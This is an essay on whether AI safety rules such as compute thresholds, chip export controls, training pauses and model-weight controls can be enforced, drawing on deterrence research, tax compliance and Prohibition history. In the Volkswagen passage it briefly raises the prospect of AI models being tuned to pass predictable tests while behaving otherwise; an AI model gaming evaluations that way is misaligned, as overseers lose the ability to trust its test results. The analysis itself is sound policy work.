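# Which AI safety rules can the law enforce? Evidence from Prohibition, drug control and gun control

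## The proposed AI rules and what enforcing them means

AI safety regulation aims to prevent the most capable artificial intelligence systems from causing large-scale harm. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York laws on the developers of the largest models took effect in 2026. Some researchers and campaigners want to go much further, up to a treaty that would halt the building of stronger systems. Whether governments could enforce such rules is a separate question from whether the rules are wise. Past enforcement offers evidence, because governments have spent more than a century trying to suppress things that people wanted to buy, sell or keep, including alcohol, narcotics and guns.

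There are four kinds of proposed rules: duties that apply above a certain scale of training, controls on chips, pauses in development, and controls on finished models. All four depend on a few facts about how companies build AI.

### Training, chips and weights

A chatbot or similar system runs on a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, computers pass enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total for one model is its training compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced models typically need tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that can cover several football fields and cost billions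 of dollars. One common chip, Nvidia's H100, sold for around $30,000 in mid-2025 and draws about as much power as an average American home, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, which argues for a halt.

Once a model is trained, its weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run it on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. They can also retrain it for a new purpose. This retraining, called fine-tuning, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

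### The four obligations

The mildest kind of rule uses a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra obligations on its developer. Developers may still train such models, but they break the law if they don't meet obligations such as reporting the model or assessing its risks. These obligations are meant to prevent the release of a model whose dangerous abilities nobody had looked for. Regulators use compute as a stand-in for danger because they can count it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that this is a compromise, since a threshold draws a line while most risks vary continuously. Existing thresholds also apply only to training. None of the regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys attaches a duty to the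 compute used to run a model.

Chip controls apply to manufacturers, exporters, resellers and, in some versions, the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Someone breaches them by selling or shipping chips to a buyer the government has barred, or by diverting chips from a lawful buyer to a barred one. The controls are meant to keep rival states and unaccountable groups from being able to train and run powerful models. Sastry and colleagues also discuss more speculative designs, such as chips that slow down or stop working when a digital licence expires.

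A pause would make a large training run itself an offence. The rule would bind anyone able to carry out such a run, including governments if the pause is a treaty, and is meant to prevent the creation of a system that no one can control. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a treaty that would set up an international monitoring body, ban large-scale training and restrict some research. The proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the campaign group ControlAI favours banning superintelligence itself rather than data centres, because chips and current AI systems have many other uses. Such a ban would be narrower but would leave inspectors with less to count.

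Controls on model weights apply to the developer that holds the file, the staff with access to it and, potentially, anyone who later receives a copy. Depending on the rule, a breach could be publishing the weights (which makes the system an open-weight model), giving them to a prohibited recipient, or securing them so poorly that they are stolen. The concern is that people could gain a dangerous ability and no developer could monitor or stop their use of it.

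### What "enforceable" means

No government secures complete obedience to any law, and few try. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the economist Stigler (1974) described the goal of enforcement as the degree of compliance that a society "believes it can afford". A city could catch almost every speeding driver if it hired enough police, but it chooses not to pay for them. A rule is therefore enforceable if the state can secure enough compliance for the rule to serve its purpose, and if the public and the state will accept the burden of enforcing it.

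A state short of inspectors can't just raise the penalty to make up for them. As a first approximation, the expected punishment is the chance of conviction times the sentence, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected fine of $100. But Stigler objects that punishments also have to increase with the seriousness of the crime. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, add that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. They recommend that lawmakers ask whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter.

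The amount of enforcement activity doesn't show whether enforcement is effective. Stigler cites the Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 inspected 12,625 plants to police fur and textile labels and settled 213 cases. Those figures don't show how many labels were accurate. A count of AI safety reports filed would have the same weakness, since a developer can file a report without changing how it trains or tests its models. Such paper compliance meets a rule's formal demands without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change.

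### Why leakage tolerance decides the verdict

How much compliance is enough depends on the rule's purpose. Leakage is the share of the forbidden activity that continues despite the rule, and leakage tolerance is how much leakage there can be before the rule fails to achieve its purpose.

Drug and alcohol laws can tolerate a fairly high number of violations, because the total harm is the sum of many small harms. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction* gives a formula from the drug-policy scholars Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, in which total harm equals the harmfulness of each use, times the intensity of use per user, times the number of users. If the number of users halves and the other two terms stay the same, total harm halves. A law that halves drinking can therefore count as a success while millions of people still break it. The other terms do not always stay the same,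 however. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) points to a period when emergency-room mentions of cocaine rose steeply while surveys showed far fewer people using it. The paper also dismisses a "Drug Free America" as no more feasible than a crime-free one. From 1989, Washington's targets were typically cuts of 10% in two years and 50% in ten.

When a single violation can cause a catastrophe, the benefit of halving violations depends not only on how severe the harm would be but also on how many people would break the rule and how dangerous each violation is. Suppose that *n* forbidden training runs go ahead, each with an independent chance *p* of ending in catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To use invented numbers, 100 runs with a 5% risk each give a 99.4% chance. A ban that stops half of them lowers it only to 92.3%, and the ban would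 have to stop 98 to bring it below 10%. With only four runs at the same risk, stopping two cuts the chance nearly in half, from 18.5% to 9.8%.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) reached a similar result with a different argument. He imagined a technology that makes mass destruction easy and estimated that halving the number of people willing to use it that way would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%. His estimate is low because nobody knows in advance how many such people it would take to bring down civilisation, and the number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the halving prevents collapse in roughly 5 to 10% of cases.

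Repeated offending helps the police. Stigler applied the same formula to a criminal's chance of being convicted at least once. If each offence carries a 10% risk of conviction, that chance is about 88% for someone who offends twenty times. A smuggler with a regular trade faces this cumulative risk, but a developer that needs only one successful run does not.

The four AI obligations differ in how much evasion they can tolerate. Chip controls meant to hold a rival back can tolerate some leakage, since blocking nine chips in ten leaves the buyer with a tenth of the capacity it wanted, though a tenth may be enough for the run in question. A missed filing under a compute threshold leaves the regulator unaware of one model, which may or may not be the one that mattered. Rules against publishing weights can tolerate almost no violations, because the first public copy can supply everyone else. A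 pause can tolerate some illegal research, and *If Anyone Builds It* reasonably defends imperfect research bans on the ground that researchers working outside the law would make slower progress. But the site's larger aim is to prevent superintelligence for decades, and one completed run would defeat that.

### Six features for comparing regimes

Alcohol, drugs, guns and AI have little in common, but they can be compared on the features that make a rule easy or hard to enforce.

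1. Number of actors bound. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a concentrated industry gives regulators fewer firms to watch, and that those firms have more capacity to comply and more reputation to lose. Where entry is cheap, rules that bind only the incumbents may just move the activity to less scrupulous suppliers.
2. Visibility of a breach. On AI the experts talk past each other here. If Anyone Builds It argues that satellites can find any large data centre. The physicist Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, replies that a model training on rented machines looks the same from outside as a weather forecast. Both can be right, since finding the building does not reveal what its chips are computing.
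3. Profit from breach. This is what the violator stands to gain, to be weighed against the expected punishment. For a company the gain is commercial. For a state it may be military, and then a fine is beside the point.
4. Ease of copying or making the good. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines on which the most advanced chips depend. That is a chokepoint: a stage of production that so few firms can perform that controlling them controls the supply. Weights have no equivalent once they are out.
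5. Existing stock, meaning units of the controlled good already in private hands when the rule begins. A ban on new supply does not touch them. For AI the stock consists of chips already sold and models already published.
6. Leakage tolerance, which sets how well a regime has to do on the other five.

### The objection to the comparison, and a reply

Alcohol, drugs and guns are consumer goods that millions of people want and thousands can supply, often through small operations that are easy to hide. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, comes from a handful of large companies whose locations are known. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that "only a few companies" can carry out a frontier training run, each once or twice a year. On this view, the history of Prohibition is irrelevant to AI rules, and the regulation of banks or power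 stations would be a better guide.

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a 2023 Brookings commentary, predicted that the US government would never mount "prohibition-era-style raids" on AI companies. It would have to rely on self-reporting, with no easy way to list who should report. The objection is serious, but the difficulty of listing companies looks overstated for training runs that need a building full of scarce chips. A regulator could start from the customer lists of chip makers and cloud companies.

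But the objection describes how frontier models are made, and two of its premises weaken once a model is finished. One is scarcity. A single leak or publication can spread a model from a few holders to many, and controlling it is then more like controlling drugs or guns than regulating banks. It may be even harder than controlling drugs or guns, because copying a file costs nothing and the original holder still has it. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

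The other premise concerns the amount of compute that training requires. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and the estimates that *The Closing Window* (2026) collects range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or about twenty months at the fastest. Developers may also stay under a threshold through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Koonin adds that a bank depends on its charter and on the central bank, whereas any of the few large AI companies could move abroad or publish its weights if it found supervision intolerable.

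The compute needed for any fixed ability is falling, but the compute needed to lead the field has been rising. Sastry and colleagues expect only a few developers to build the strongest models for as long as larger training runs keep producing better ones. If so, rules for those developers should be easier to enforce than a rule meant to permanently stop anyone from getting a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because the number of people able to break that kind of rule grows each year.

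## Why people and companies obey the law

Few people obey a rule only because an officer is watching, and no agency could watch everyone. Research on compliance therefore asks what a threat of punishment can achieve, and what makes people comply without one. The American jurist Roscoe Pound, who later sat on the Wickersham Commission on Prohibition, approached the problem from the side of failure. His essay *The Limits of Effective Legal Action* (1917) names five limits on what legal rules can do:

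1. Courts often have trouble establishing the facts to which a rule applies.
2. Some duties matter a great deal morally but are too intangible to enforce, such as gratitude.
3. People can do serious harm in ways too subtle for a court to deal with.
4. Legal rules and remedies do not suit many human relationships, or some serious wrongs.
5. The law depends on individuals to set it in motion, and they need a motive for doing so.

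A duty to develop AI "responsibly" would run into the second limit because the word is vague. A duty to report every training run above a set number of operations is far more definite, but it runs into the first limit because the regulator has to find out how many operations a company performed. The fifth limit may be the most difficult for AI. Burglary victims call the police, but neither party to a drug sale wants to, and an unreported training run has no victim to complain until something goes wrong. The regulator therefore needs someone else, such as an inspector, an employee or a supplier, to provide the information.

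According to Fuller's summary in *The Law's Precarious Hold on Life* (1969), Pound also warned that turning to law in answer to every social alarm can destroy its effectiveness even for the tasks it suits. Fuller himself had nearly the opposite concern, that some laws fail because there is too little established practice around them to support even modest demands. A duty to assess a model's dangers faces this difficulty. If engineers have no agreed method for the assessment, an inspector has nothing to compare the company's work with.

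### The price of breaking a rule

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from an article that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this view offenders do not differ from other people in their basic motives. They face different costs and benefits. The expected value of an offence is:

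EU = *p*U(Y − *f*) + (1 − *p*)U(Y)

Here *p* is the chance of conviction, Y is the gain from the offence, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and U measures how much the offender values a given amount of money. For someone indifferent to risk, the formula reduces to Y − *pf*, so breaking the rule is worthwhile whenever the gain exceeds the expected punishment, *pf*.

Suppose a developer could gain $20 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing its model early. If the fine is $100 million and the developer has a 10% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $10 million, so skipping the test is profitable. Doubling either the fine or the chance of detection would bring the developer to the break-even point. But if the developer owns only $150 million, a court cannot collect more than that, so at a 10% chance of detection the expected penalty cannot exceed $15 million,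 however large the fine. Deterring this company would require a detection rate above 13.3%.

A rich company can pay a fine, but it may gain billions by breaking the law. Curl and Rozenshtein note that firms may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. The penalties in AI statutes therefore have to be judged against the possible gains. Illegal sellers make a similar calculation and add a risk premium to their prices to cover the expected cost of breaking the law.

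Raising penalties can look cheaper than catching more offenders, because writing a longer sentence into law seems to cost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously. He thought this helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with low odds of capture. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think the penalty is excessive. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, so its net cost to society is little more than the expense of collecting it, whereas a prison term hurts the prisoner and also costs taxpayers money. Large fines are therefore a cheap way for society to punish companies, provided that somebody detects the breach.

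### Certainty and severity

Judges in Becker's time said that the chance of conviction deters offenders more than the size of the sentence. Becker pointed out that this would follow if offenders like risk. A 10% chance of losing $100 and a 20% chance of losing $50 both cost $10 on average, but someone who likes risk prefers the first because it offers a better chance of losing nothing. Raising the chance of conviction therefore deters such a person more than raising the penalty by the same proportion. Early US data on seven serious crimes fitted this pattern.

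Simpler explanations are that many offenders don't know what the sentence is, and that the twelfth year of a prison term is a long way off. The criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013) reviewed the later evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters, while lengthening sentences that are already long adds little. This is a narrower claim than that certain punishment deters, because the good evidence concerns the chance of being caught, and much of it comes from studies of visible policing. There is less evidence that a higher chance of prison after arrest has the same effect.

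Harsher sentences do deter some crime. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Helland and Tabarrok compared Californians with two serious convictions, who faced 25 years to life for a third, with Californians who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser offence. The threat of the longer sentence lowered felony arrests by 17 to 20%, a modest reduction for a threat of life in prison.

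Making punishment more certain does not reduce crime everywhere. In Hawaii's HOPE programme, judges jailed probationers for a few days after every violation, instead of ignoring most violations and eventually imposing years in prison. In Hawken and Kleiman's 2009 trial, police rearrested 21% of HOPE participants within a year, against 47% of the comparison group. Lattimore and colleagues (2016) then tested the model on more than 1,500 people in four other states and found no general reduction in rearrests. The original result may have depended heavily on one determined judge and unusually close cooperation between local agencies.

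Curl and Rozenshtein infer from research on the certainty of punishment that governments may gain more from paying for monitoring of AI companies than from raising statutory penalties. They add that well-publicised cases may matter more for their effect on the risk other companies perceive than for their effect on the defendant. Both inferences seem sound, though the evidence comes mostly from street crime. A company with a legal department knows the maximum penalty and can plan ten years ahead, so severe penalties should deter companies more than they deter burglars. But the executive who approves a breach may have left by the time the company is fined, which would weaken the deterrent.

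### Obedience without fear

Most people don't steal, even when they could do so without being caught. The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). His team telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. They asked people how often they had broken six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting. They also asked whether people expected to be caught, whether they considered each offence wrong, what their friends would think, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and courts.

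Tyler called this sense of obligation, together with general support for the authorities, legitimacy. People who scored high on it reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for fear of punishment, the views of friends and personal morality. Morality had a stronger influence than legitimacy, and fear of being caught had little. In the second round of interviews, Tyler also looked at how dealings with the police and courts changed people's views. Legitimacy depended more on whether people thought officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had won or lost.

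Tyler asked about minor offences and relied on what people admitted in telephone interviews. A larger problem is showing that fair treatment causes obedience. Nagin and Telep (2017), in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, accepted that fair treatment, legitimacy and obedience are correlated, but found little evidence that treating people more fairly makes them more likely to obey the law. Law-abiding people may simply think better of the police, and the police may treat them better because they are polite.

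A later experiment partly supports Tyler. Weisburd and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 120 high-crime street areas in three American cities to officers with intensive training in fair treatment or to officers without it. Reported crime was 14% lower in the areas with trained officers. But residents there did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate, so something other than perceived legitimacy may have produced the drop.

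For AI rules, legitimacy research applies more to people than to corporations, because engineers may feel an obligation to obey and a company cannot. Engineers who think a safety rule is reasonable are more likely to follow it when nobody checks and to object when a manager proposes a way round it, while those who think it is a favour to a competitor may help the company evade it. Both predictions are extrapolations from research on speeding and shoplifting in Chicago, and no study has tested them in an AI laboratory.

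### When somebody else reports the facts

Income tax offers a cleaner test of how information affects compliance, because the same tax authority applies the same penalties whether or not it can see the income. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates how much of each type of income taxpayers misreport. In projections published in October 2024, it put the total shortfall for tax year 2022 at $696 billion, about 15% of the tax owed, before late payments and enforcement.

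| What the IRS receives | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Report from a third party, and tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| Report from a third party, no withholding | Interest, dividends | 6% |
| Partial reporting | Capital gains | 15% |
| Little or no reporting | Sole traders' profits | 55% |

The report alone accounts for most of the improvement, even without tax withholding. But waiters and shopkeepers may differ from salaried staff in other ways. The 55% is also partly a statistical estimate, because auditors miss much hidden income and the IRS scales up what they find.

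*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) addresses the first of these problems with an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority audited a random half of them without warning. Taxpayers evaded almost no tax on income that employers or banks had reported, but they evaded a substantial amount on income they reported themselves. Their social background explained little by comparison. The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly selected employees, telling some that it would certainly audit them and others that it would audit half the people in their group. The letters raised self-reported income, and the warning of a certain audit raised it more. They could do little to raise declarations of income that third parties reported, because taxpayers were already declaring almost all of it.

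Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) argued in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* that if a large firm and its employees agreed to hide wages and split the tax savings, they could not keep the agreement secret. The firm needs accurate accounts to run its business, many employees see them, and any one of those employees can report the fraud. A business with two employees that deals in cash can hide wages easily. Employers also have a reason to report wages in full, because they deduct them from their taxable profits.

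This argument applies well to large AI developers. A major training run involves many engineers and leaves detailed records, and a cloud company that rents out thousands of chips for it knows who paid for them. The regulator could require the cloud company to report the customer instead of waiting for the customer to report itself. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly say that regulators depend on whistleblowers, audits and investigations where they can't easily observe compliance.

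The comparison with payroll has two weaknesses. Several cloud companies own stakes in the AI developers they serve, so they may lack the employer's reason to report accurately. And a developer that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to report on its training. Its chip supplier and electricity company can report what it bought and how much power it used, but not what it computed.

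### What deters companies

The evidence on companies is less clear than the evidence on individuals. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) combined the available research on corporate offending. They found no reliable effect from passing a law or punishing violators alone, but they did find one when agencies used several measures together. Regular inspections that included some advice or education also looked promising.

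The best single piece of evidence on inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety agency chose some firms for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Because the choice was random, the drop cannot be explained by inspectors visiting firms that were about to improve anyway.

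Punishing one firm can also affect others, though not quite as Becker's formula implies. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) surveyed 233 American firms about environmental penalties. Only 42% could identify the major case in their industry that the researchers had in mind, but 89% could recall some penalty against another firm, and 63% said they had taken action after hearing of one. The researchers concluded that most of these firms were already complying. They thought news of a penalty mainly reminded firms to check their procedures and reassured them that cheating competitors would be punished.

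Being large and visible does not guarantee that a company will obey the law. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Regulators tested Volkswagen's cars for years, but the fraud came to light only after independent researchers measured emissions during ordinary driving. A regulator that tests AI models under conditions the developer can predict could be deceived in the same way.

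### Escalating sanctions

Prosecuting every fault antagonises firms that meant to comply, but some firms ignore inspectors who only give advice. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed a way to combine advice and punishment. The regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator sends a warning letter, then moves to civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally permanent revocation. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the bottom, as long as firms believed that the regulator was able and willing to revoke their licences.

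The method requires the regulator to deal with the same firm repeatedly and to notice whether it has changed its conduct. Both are easier with five large AI developers than with fifty thousand restaurants. The harshest penalties, at the top of the pyramid, are harder to use, because a government that relies on a company's models may hesitate to shut them down, and the company will know this. Curl and Rozenshtein also cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries gain enough lobbying power to capture their regulators. Having so few firms may therefore make them harder to punish. To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups access to the same information as the regulator, so that they could object when it let a firm off too lightly.

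Escalation also depends on the first breach being survivable. It is reasonable to expect that of a late safety report, but a single violation can defeat a pause or a ban on publishing model weights.

### How firms comply on paper

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how companies can show a regulator that they are responding to a law without doing much about the problem it addresses. She studied how American organisations responded to civil rights law, which banned employment discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up offices and complaint procedures. These measures showed that an employer took the law seriously, whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted.

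*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such procedures as evidence that an employer had complied, often without asking whether the procedures worked. Companies had in effect supplied the standard by which judges assessed them. This form of paper compliance is especially durable because the company doesn't have to lie to anyone.

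Some formal measures do change conduct. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for the result did considerably more, and made the other measures work better. A regulator can therefore expect more from a rule that makes someone inside the firm answer for the outcome.

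AI safety law is at an early stage of the same process. Terms such as "adequate safeguards" are vague, and developers know more than anyone else about what they could mean. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a regulator can easily check whether a company has submitted a model for review before release, but will struggle to check whether its internal practices match its public commitments. A safety report's effect on decisions to train or release a model depends on whether anyone outside the company can test its contents.

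### Which findings apply to a few large firms

The case for putting monitoring before heavier penalties comes from research on street crime, but the California inspections support it for businesses too, which makes it stronger for AI developers. Third-party reporting should also work for AI developers, because large organisations keep records and cannot easily silence all their staff. Edelman's findings already come from organisations, and an AI developer has more influence over what its rules mean than most employers have.

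Tyler's results and the HOPE and three-strikes findings are about individuals. The corporate studies mostly cover ordinary workplaces where a violation saves a modest amount of money. None of these studies examined a handful of firms competing for hundreds of billions of dollars, and a 9.4% fall in injuries across 409 workplaces is weak evidence of whether one particular company would give up that much money to obey the law.

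All of this research also assumes that a court can reach the defendant. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that ordinary enforcement needs someone identifiable within the jurisdiction, which excludes foreign adversaries and anonymous users. Even a large fine would do little to deter them, so a government has to control something they need, such as chips.

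## Alcohol Prohibition: leaks in the legal supply and a weak enforcement service

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States tried to stop people drinking by cutting off the supply of alcohol. It could not cut off the whole supply, because industry needed alcohol to make dyes and fuel, doctors prescribed it, and churches used wine. The government had to let lawful users get alcohol while keeping it from everyone else. A government that restricts AI chips faces a similar task.

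The fullest account of Prohibition enforcement is the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931). Historians usually call this body the Wickersham Commission, after its chairman, George Wickersham. It could not compel testimony, but it heard from officials, prosecutors, employers, union leaders and social workers, and had government surveys of nearly every state.

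### What the law banned and what it left legal

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of "intoxicating liquors" for drinking. Congress supplied the details in the National Prohibition Act of 1919 (the Volstead Act), which counted any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating. Nobody gets drunk on a drink that weak, and many people resented the limit as arbitrary.

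Federal law did not make it a crime to buy or drink alcohol. Householders could keep liquor they had acquired lawfully and serve it to family and guests, so the ban did not cover the existing stock in private cellars. Brewers could make "near beer" by brewing real beer and then removing most of the alcohol.

One exemption covered "non-intoxicating" cider and fruit juice made for home use. Some federal courts applied the 0.5% alcohol limit to these drinks. Others held that the limit didn't apply, so a jury had to decide in each case whether the home-made wine was intoxicating. The government never asked the Supreme Court to settle the question, and in practice it left home winemakers alone.

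### How much people drank

Nobody recorded illegal sales, so economists have to infer drinking from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60–70%.

It is harder to tell how much of the drop the ban caused. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) examines deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes. The death rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But the rate began falling in 1908 and had nearly reached its low point by 1919, before the amendment took effect. Some of the steepest falls came in New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which had no state ban at the time.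 Earlier writers credited Prohibition with a fall of almost 50% by comparing years such as 1915 and 1925, which included part of the decline from before the amendment.

Dills and Miron therefore compared cirrhosis death rates across states and years. They controlled for the previous year's rate, because cirrhosis rates change slowly, and for age, income and alcohol taxes. They also used the British cirrhosis rate as a rough measure of changing attitudes to drink. They concluded that national Prohibition lowered cirrhosis deaths by 10–20%. Depending on the choice of controls, their estimates ranged from a 31% reduction to a 21% increase, and averaged a reduction of about 13%.

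Cirrhosis deaths are an imperfect measure of drinking. The disease can take years to develop, but a damaged liver may partly recover once drinking stops, so deaths may respond faster to a fall in drinking than to a rise. The death rate also reflects heavy drinking more than light drinking. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban had a modest effect on consumption and may even have increased it.

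The economist Jeffrey Miron worked on all three papers, so the gap between their results does not reflect a dispute between rival groups of researchers. The 1991 paper estimated how much people drank compared with the years before the ban. The later papers tried to separate the ban's effect from that of other changes. People could have drunk a third less in the late 1920s than before the war even if Prohibition did not cause the whole drop.

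The evidence from repeal is also inconclusive. Miron and Zwiebel found that consumption was almost the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and took about a decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. Perhaps the law had stopped restraining anyone by 1933. But drinking habits may also have been slow to return, and the Depression had left many people with little money for alcohol.

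Dills and Miron cite an estimate that alcohol prices rose by about 500%. If drinkers had responded to this increase as they usually respond to price changes, cirrhosis would have almost disappeared, but it did not. Heavy drinkers may have paid whatever they had to, or prices may have risen much less than 500%. The estimate ignores general inflation of about 75%, and the cheapest drinks sometimes cost less during Prohibition than before it. The commission, which treated price as a fair measure of enforcement, found good whisky on sale almost everywhere at prices that well-off people could easily afford.

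The evidence best supports a sharp early fall in drinking followed by a substantial recovery. According to the Wickersham Commission, Prohibition had early success because lawbreakers were disorganised at first and did not learn how strict enforcement would be until after 1921.

### Smuggling and the Detroit river

Most smuggled liquor came from Canada. Cars and lorries carried it over the land border. Ships waited off the coast, beyond the Coast Guard's reach, for small boats to collect their cargo. Smugglers also routed Canadian whisky through places with few drinkers. In the five years to 1929, Canada's declared whisky exports to St Pierre and Miquelon, two small French islands off Newfoundland, nearly quadrupled, and its declared whisky exports to British Honduras more than tripled.

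Inspecting everything would have halted lawful trade. At the ports, customs officers usually opened one case in ten, picked at random. Dock workers sometimes defeated the check by swapping the cases. Some gangs could profit even if only one boatload in five got through.

At Detroit, the federal agencies managed to coordinate their work, and declared shipments of liquor from the Canadian bank opposite the city fell sharply. The Detroit figures alone would have suggested success, but shipments from other points between Lake Huron and Lake Erie rose by more than the Detroit shipments fell. This is called displacement, where a forbidden activity shifts to another place, supplier, route or product after the authorities shut one down.

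Canada helped in July 1930 by refusing to clear liquor for direct export to the United States. The commission welcomed the move but doubted that it had stopped the smuggling, because Canadian distillers were producing more each year even though Canadians were not drinking more.

When Lincoln Andrews, a retired general, took charge of Prohibition enforcement in 1925, only 170 customs patrolmen and 110 Prohibition agents guarded both land borders. The commission put the land boundaries at 3,700 miles, or about 13 miles per man if all 280 were on duty at once. Andrews told a Senate inquiry in 1926 that he hoped to have 1,500 or 1,600 men and thought this would stop the smuggling. He did not expect it to reduce the supply of liquor much, because the main source at the time was alcohol that American distilleries had made legally.

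### The permit system for industrial alcohol

Moving goods from a lawful use into a forbidden one is called diversion. To prevent it, the government relied on permits and on denaturing, which means adding chemicals that make alcohol unfit to drink. By 1930 the system worked as follows:

1. A company needed a basic permit to produce industrial alcohol. Fewer than thirty companies held one, and they ran about fifty plants.
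2. From 1928, the government fixed the industry's total output each year and allotted every plant a share.
3. Each plant had to keep its outlets under lock. A government official called a storekeeper-gauger attended all operations, and the company filed detailed reports.
4. The distillery or a separate plant denatured the alcohol. Anyone could buy completely denatured alcohol without a permit. Some industries could not use it because the additives would spoil their products, so they bought specially denatured alcohol, which contained additives that were easier to remove.
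5. A business needed a permit to withdraw specially denatured alcohol. Once it had sold its product, officials had little power to find out where the alcohol went.

Control was fairly good at the first step and got worse from there. Officials could investigate each of the thirty companies before granting permits, and they could cap the output of the fifty plants. But the locks and reports were less effective than they looked. Modern distilleries ran too fast for the gaugers, and measuring the output took more physics and chemistry than most gaugers knew. The commission concluded that the real safeguard was the large producers' honesty. It had no reason to doubt them, but it worried that they might become less scrupulous if they lost their lawful market to cheaper synthetic alcohol.

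The independent denaturing plants were much worse. Few had a genuine business reason to exist, and so much alcohol went missing from them that the commission wanted Congress to ban them. By 1931 the government had already reduced their number to a minimum.

Most diversion, however, took place among the customers for specially denatured alcohol. A skilled chemist with the right equipment could recover drinkable alcohol from almost any mixture. The government could not ban specially denatured alcohol without closing many lawful industries. It could have traced each delivery to its final user, but only by inspecting and restricting a great many businesses that were not used to such interference. The commission asked for a modest version of this, letting inspectors examine the premises and records of wholesalers and retailers.

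These gaps explain how large amounts of alcohol could escape from a system with few producers. The Director of Prohibition estimated that 9 million proof gallons leaked in the year to June 1930, and a statistician put the figure at 15 million. A proof gallon is a US gallon of liquid that is half alcohol. Both figures were largely guesswork, since they relied on samples of seized liquor and on assumptions about industry's real need for alcohol. The leak came to between 0.07 and 0.12 proof gallons for each of about 122 million Americans. Before the war, the average American drank nearly 1.5 gallons of spirits a year. Industrial alcohol was therefore a serious leak by 1930, but it could not have supplied most of the country's drinking.

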